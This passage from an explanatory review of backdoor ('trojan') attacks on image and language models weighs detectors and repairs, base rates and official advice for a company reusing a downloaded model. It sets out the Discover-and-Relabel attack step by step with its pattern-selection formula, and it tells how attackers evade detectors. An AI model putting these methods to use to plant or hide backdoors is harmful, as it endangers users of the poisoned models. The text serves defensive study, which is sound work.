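Sun and colleagues' overall result was 56 out of 108, but about half of their attacks rarely worked. The method found 45 of the 53 attacks that succeeded at least 60 per cent of the time, and named the right task in those cases. The false-alarm figure comes from a mixed set of Llama and Qwen models.

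Khilar's detector scored perfectly on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, but failed against an attacker who knew the method. When the attacker added the detector's statistic to the training as a penalty, the detector found neither of the two trojans tested, and the attack success rate stayed at 100 per cent. Sun and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because an attacker can rotate between five names for the same thing so that no single name appears often enough for the method to work.

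### How general these defences are

Microsoft's scanner is about as specialised as Neural Cleanse. The scanner works best on triggers that are a fixed string with a fixed response, while Neural Cleanse works best on a small fixed patch with a single target class. The scanner is less effective against triggers based on topics or writing styles, much as Neural Cleanse was against blended or warped triggers.

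Text does offer defenders one possible advantage, since they may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports Microsoft on this point, finding that other words could also activate the trojans it studied and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking triggers seldom worked on their models. An attacker can evidently make a trojan respond to a precise trigger, and adversarial training did so by accident in *Sleeper Agents*.

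Sun and colleagues deal with unknown targets by searching a list of 141 possible tasks, much as a defence for a traffic-sign classifier can search its 43 signs. The list has to include the attacker's task. When they removed that task from the list, their method classified 100 of the 108 trojaned models as clean.

The gap is wider for repair. SEAM, ETF-FT and MergeGuard modify an image classifier without information about the trigger, and in their developers' tests they often cut the ASR to a few per cent. No repair method has shown comparable results on a varied, hidden set of language models. The best fidelity in TrojAI's test on such a set was 0.52. The models in all these experiments were also small. Microsoft's largest had 14 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion among areas TrojAI left largely unexplored.

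## A company that downloads a pre-trained model

Suppose a small company surveys road signs for local councils. It downloads a public image model and trains it further on 4,000 of its own photographs to recognise each kind of sign. Nobody at the company saw the original training or has a particular reason to suspect the model. Which published defences the company can use depends on five conditions.

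| What a defence may need | Does the company have it? | Defences that need it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Yes | Every repair that prunes or fine-tunes |
| Trusted clean images | Yes for its own signs, no for the original training set | Nearly all repairs |
| Computing time | Enough for one model | Trigger searches over many classes, above all |
| Known trojaned models to learn from | Almost certainly not | PSMA and other trained detectors |
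| Samples of the trigger | Not unless it has already caught an attack | Spectral filtering |

Having the weights is an advantage because a company with only black-box access through an online service could not repair the model.

The company's photographs can also help. Many defences assume the defender has clean images from the original training set, which Abad and colleagues consider unrealistic for models on public sites. They recommend designing defences that work with other images of the same general kind, which the company has once it has adapted the model to road signs. The company must also be able to trust its photographs. If it bought them or copied them from the web, some could be poisoned, and a few bad reference images were enough to weaken PSMA.

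Known trojaned models are much harder to get. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and their mitigations, NIST (2025) notes that training a detector on examples can require training thousands of models first. The TrojAI programme has published collections of such models, but they may not resemble the one the company downloaded. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors worked despite a change of network design but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A publisher may not disclose those settings, or could lie about them.

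One TrojAI approach avoids the problem by training several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model and testing whether their weights differ from the suspect model's in an unusual way. Reese and colleagues count it among the most successful methods for checking a single model with little data. However, it only checks whether the model has a trojan and doesn't give the company a repaired model.

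Without trigger samples, the company can only use repairs that need just the weights and some clean images, such as FT-SAM, SAU and SEAM. It can then check that the model still reads signs correctly, but it cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR), so it will not know whether the repair removed the Trojan.

### What a check costs

Research papers seldom help a company to budget for a defence. Abad and colleagues found that only about 5 per cent of the papers they reviewed reported running time. Their own 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing, which gives an average of

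170 × 24 ÷ 2,798 ≈ 1.5 hours per run

The true average is higher, because this figure leaves out every run that timed out and all runs of Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, which search for triggers. The figure also combines results for small handwritten digits and large photographs. On ImageNet-1K, some runs hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

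Spending an hour and a half to check one model is practical. Checking 1,000 uploaded models this way would take a website about 61 days on a single machine, and new uploads would keep arriving.

### What an alarm means

Suppose that 10 of those 1,000 models have trojans, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. It flags 9 of the 10 trojaned models and 99 of the 990 clean ones, or 108 in all. The chance that a flagged model really has a trojan is therefore

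9 ÷ 108 ≈ 8.3 per cent

A good detector can thus be wrong about 11 of every 12 models it flags, because clean models are so much more common than trojaned ones. The true share of trojaned models is unknown. If it were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, fewer than 1 in 1,000 flagged models would be trojaned.

A pass is more informative. The detector clears 892 models, one of which has a trojan, so the risk falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. That figure holds only if the detector catches 90 per cent of trojans with the attacker's kind of trigger. If it catches only half of them, 5 of the 896 models it clears have a trojan, and the risk is still about 0.6 per cent.

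The company can often respond to an alarm by downloading a different model, which costs far less than discarding one it had paid to train. It could also run a second detector on the flagged models. If that detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 trojaned and 10 clean models would still be flagged, so an alarm from both would be right about 45 per cent of the time. But two detectors that search for small patches would probably make many of the same mistakes. Reese and colleagues report that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team, although the benefit of combining varied on models held back for a final check.

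### What a repair leaves behind

A repair that cuts the ASR from nearly 100 per cent to 10 per cent sounds like a success. If an attacker can try ten times, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the repair would have to reduce the ASR to about 0.5 per cent. Few of the repairs described so far did this reliably.

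Real attempts are not fully independent. The same file normally produces the same answer every time, so the attacker needs different pictures, and a weakened trigger may fail on all of them for the same reason. The attacker may also learn which pictures work best. The risk depends too on how many attempts the system allows. A door camera that locks after three failed attempts would reduce the chance of a success to about 27 per cent, but another system might accept unlimited uploads.

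### A trojan that survives reuse with clean data

The company may want a smaller model that runs on a computer inside its survey vehicle. A common way to make one is distillation, which trains a small student model to match the outputs of the downloaded model, called the teacher. This should keep most trojans out of the student, because its training doesn't include the teacher's responses to the trigger.

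In October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, described an attack that gets round this. Instead of inventing a trigger, their method, Discover-and-Relabel (DAR), uses a pattern that many clean images already contain:

1. Choose one part of the image to examine. One version of the attack uses a 4 by 4 pixel patch in the bottom right corner. Another uses the picture's lowest frequencies, which describe its broad areas of light and colour.
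2. Find a pattern that is common in that part of the clean training images.
3. Change the labels of the images closest to that pattern to the target class, without altering any pixels, and train the model.
4. To attack the finished model, copy the pattern into the same part of any other image.

For the second step, the attacker chooses the pattern *p* that minimises

Q_ρ( d(φ(x), p) )

Here φ(x) is the chosen part of image *x*, and *d* is its distance from *p*. Q_ρ is the distance within which a share ρ of the images lie. With ρ set to 0.05, the search finds the pattern whose closest 5 per cent of images lie within the smallest distance. Lee and colleagues used 5 per cent for the corner patch and 3 per cent for the frequencies.

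When the company later runs clean images through the trojaned model, some happen to match the pattern. The model gives them the attacker's label, and the student learns the rule from those labels.

Lee and colleagues trained trojaned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, then used clean images to distill each one into a smaller ResNet-18. They also applied repair methods directly to the ResNet-50 networks. One method, CLP, prunes the channels that could most strongly amplify a change in their input. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each case.

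| Trigger | No defence | Distillation | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | SAU | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.11% | 0.11% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Blended | 99.89% | 0.10% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 65.2% | 87.9% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 99.98% | 0.09% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Fake reflection | 97.73% | 0.80% | 92.3% | 48.5% | 37.1% | 87.2% |
| DAR, corner patch | 99.95% | 96.23% | 35.2% | 43.6% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
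| DAR, low frequencies | 100% | 96.65% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Distillation into a new network was the only method that stopped all four older triggers, including the blended one, which is hard for most repairs to remove. It failed completely against DAR. The student trained from the low-frequency version had a clean accuracy of 70.08 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for a student with a clean teacher, so ordinary testing would not have revealed a problem.

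No repair in the table stopped the low-frequency version. Lee and colleagues suggest that its pattern is concentrated in certain classes, so the network also uses it to recognise ordinary images, and removing it would harm that recognition. On a ResNet-18, fine-tuning did lower this trojan's ASR to 3.0 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 68.17 to 54.7 per cent.

CLP removed the corner-patch version from both networks. That result needs some caution because the ResNet-50's reported clean accuracy rose from 73.12 to 78.4 per cent, which is surprising for pruning. The researchers also reported results for the best of several pruning thresholds, and the company could not identify that threshold without trigger samples.

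Lee and colleagues tried to clean the inputs by blurring the pictures or compressing them heavily, but the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 99 per cent for both versions. STRIP cut the low-frequency version's ASR to 38.4 per cent on the ResNet-50 but left it at 95.8 per cent on the ResNet-18.

The trojan also survived distillation with computer-generated pictures. The resulting students recognised only about 15 per cent of clean ImageNet pictures, yet their ASR was 94.76 per cent for the corner patch and 100 per cent for the low-frequency trigger. When the researchers distilled with pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, the ASR was at least 94.68 per cent if the target class was among them and zero if it was not.

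This limit may protect the road-sign company, whose labels are all new. But Lee and colleagues did not test a switch to entirely new labels, and older evidence casts doubt on that protection. The *BadNets* trojan still lowered accuracy after a network trained on US signs was retrained on Swedish ones, and NIST describes "latent" trojans that attackers design to survive retraining of a model's last few layers. DAR also requires the attacker to control the training labels and change tens of thousands of them. That is difficult for an outsider who can only add data but easy for someone who trains and publishes a model.

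### Evidence of real harm

Three kinds of evidence often appear together in discussions of this threat, and only one of them concerns trojans in the sense used here.

Model files can contain malicious code, and some file formats can run it when a user opens the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) covers this risk in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance it issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, including the UK, the US and New Zealand, and updated in March 2026. The agencies cite 2025 research showing that people were still uploading such files to popular sharing sites without security checks flagging them. The malicious code attacks the company's computers without needing a trigger, and the network in the file may classify every picture correctly.

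Reese and colleagues discuss three demonstrations of what an attacker could do, none of which was a criminal attack. In PoisonGPT, researchers published a tampered language model under a name that resembled a legitimate one. The security researcher Will Pearce explained in 2023 that some large training sets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address and replace the images there. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems that gave them access to other users' private models.

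There have also been real attacks on training data. NIST lists three: users who corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day in 2016, spammers who sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and people who submitted altered ransomware samples to the VirusTotal service to make it misclassify that ransomware. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, so the road-sign company would face a similar risk if it regularly retrained its model on pictures from the public. None of the three attacks involved a secret trigger in a finished model.

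As of January 2026, there was no confirmed case of a trojan in the weights of a deployed model. Reese and colleagues wrote then that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild", and that running TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories had revealed no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The joint guidance states that hostile actors already poison AI training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it doesn't describe a case with a hidden trigger.

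The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that such attacks are uncommon. Attackers may have little need for them while a malicious file can take over a computer directly. But the lack of cases is weak evidence that public models are clean, because a good trojan passes ordinary tests and a victim may dismiss a single wrong answer as a normal error. Scans also miss unfamiliar triggers. If a detector catches only one in ten trojans of a new kind and scans ten models that contain one, it will miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

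### What official advice recommends

Official bodies do not tell companies to rely on any single repair. Reese and colleagues recommend "defense in depth", which combines careful sourcing, checks on a model's origin, input filtering, ordinary computer security and continuous monitoring. For critical systems, they also want a dedicated team to attack the model before anyone uses it. Some of these measures depend on the trigger more than others.

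**Provenance** means knowing where a model came from and what has happened to it since. The joint guidance recommends using reputable publishers, documenting the training data, and keeping a register of the exact model versions that the company has tested and approved. It also recommends checking each file's hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. This would catch a copy altered on its way to the company, whether the trigger was a patch, a warp or anything else, but not a trojan that the publisher had included from the start, because the hash would still match. File formats that store only weights and cannot run code protect the computer, but they do nothing about a trojan.

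The effectiveness of **checks and repairs before use** depends heavily on the trigger. NIST notes that most mitigations target fixed patterns in convolutional image classifiers, and that triggers based on meaning or on changes across the input would challenge many of them. The joint guidance lists pruning, compression and fine-tuning as effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious changes to a model. Lee and colleagues' results support this for a BadNets patch or a warp, but not for a blended trigger, which still had an attack success rate of 99.9 per cent after fine-tuning.

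**Runtime filtering** has the same weakness. Reese and colleagues suggest a lightweight filter that rejects suspicious inputs straight away, followed by a slower process that uses the rejected inputs to correct the model. This saves computing time, but the slower process never receives a trigger that the filter misses.

**Monitoring and limits on the model's power** depend least on the trigger, because they deal with the model's answers and their consequences. NIST advises designers to treat a model as an untrusted component and to reduce the damage a bad output could do. The road-sign company could compare each result with the council's existing register of signs. If the model reports a speed limit where the register lists a stop sign, an employee checks the photograph before anyone changes the record. This works equally well for a sticker, a faint pattern or a low-frequency change, and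 it also catches ordinary mistakes.

Such a comparison requires a second source of information and enough time to use it, which a survey company has but a car approaching a junction may lack. Monitoring also finds a trojan only after someone has used it. The company should keep the photographs that caused the alarm, because they may contain the trigger. With enough of them, it could fine-tune the model on triggered images with the correct labels, the only repair that still worked after Min and colleagues tried to revive the trojans.
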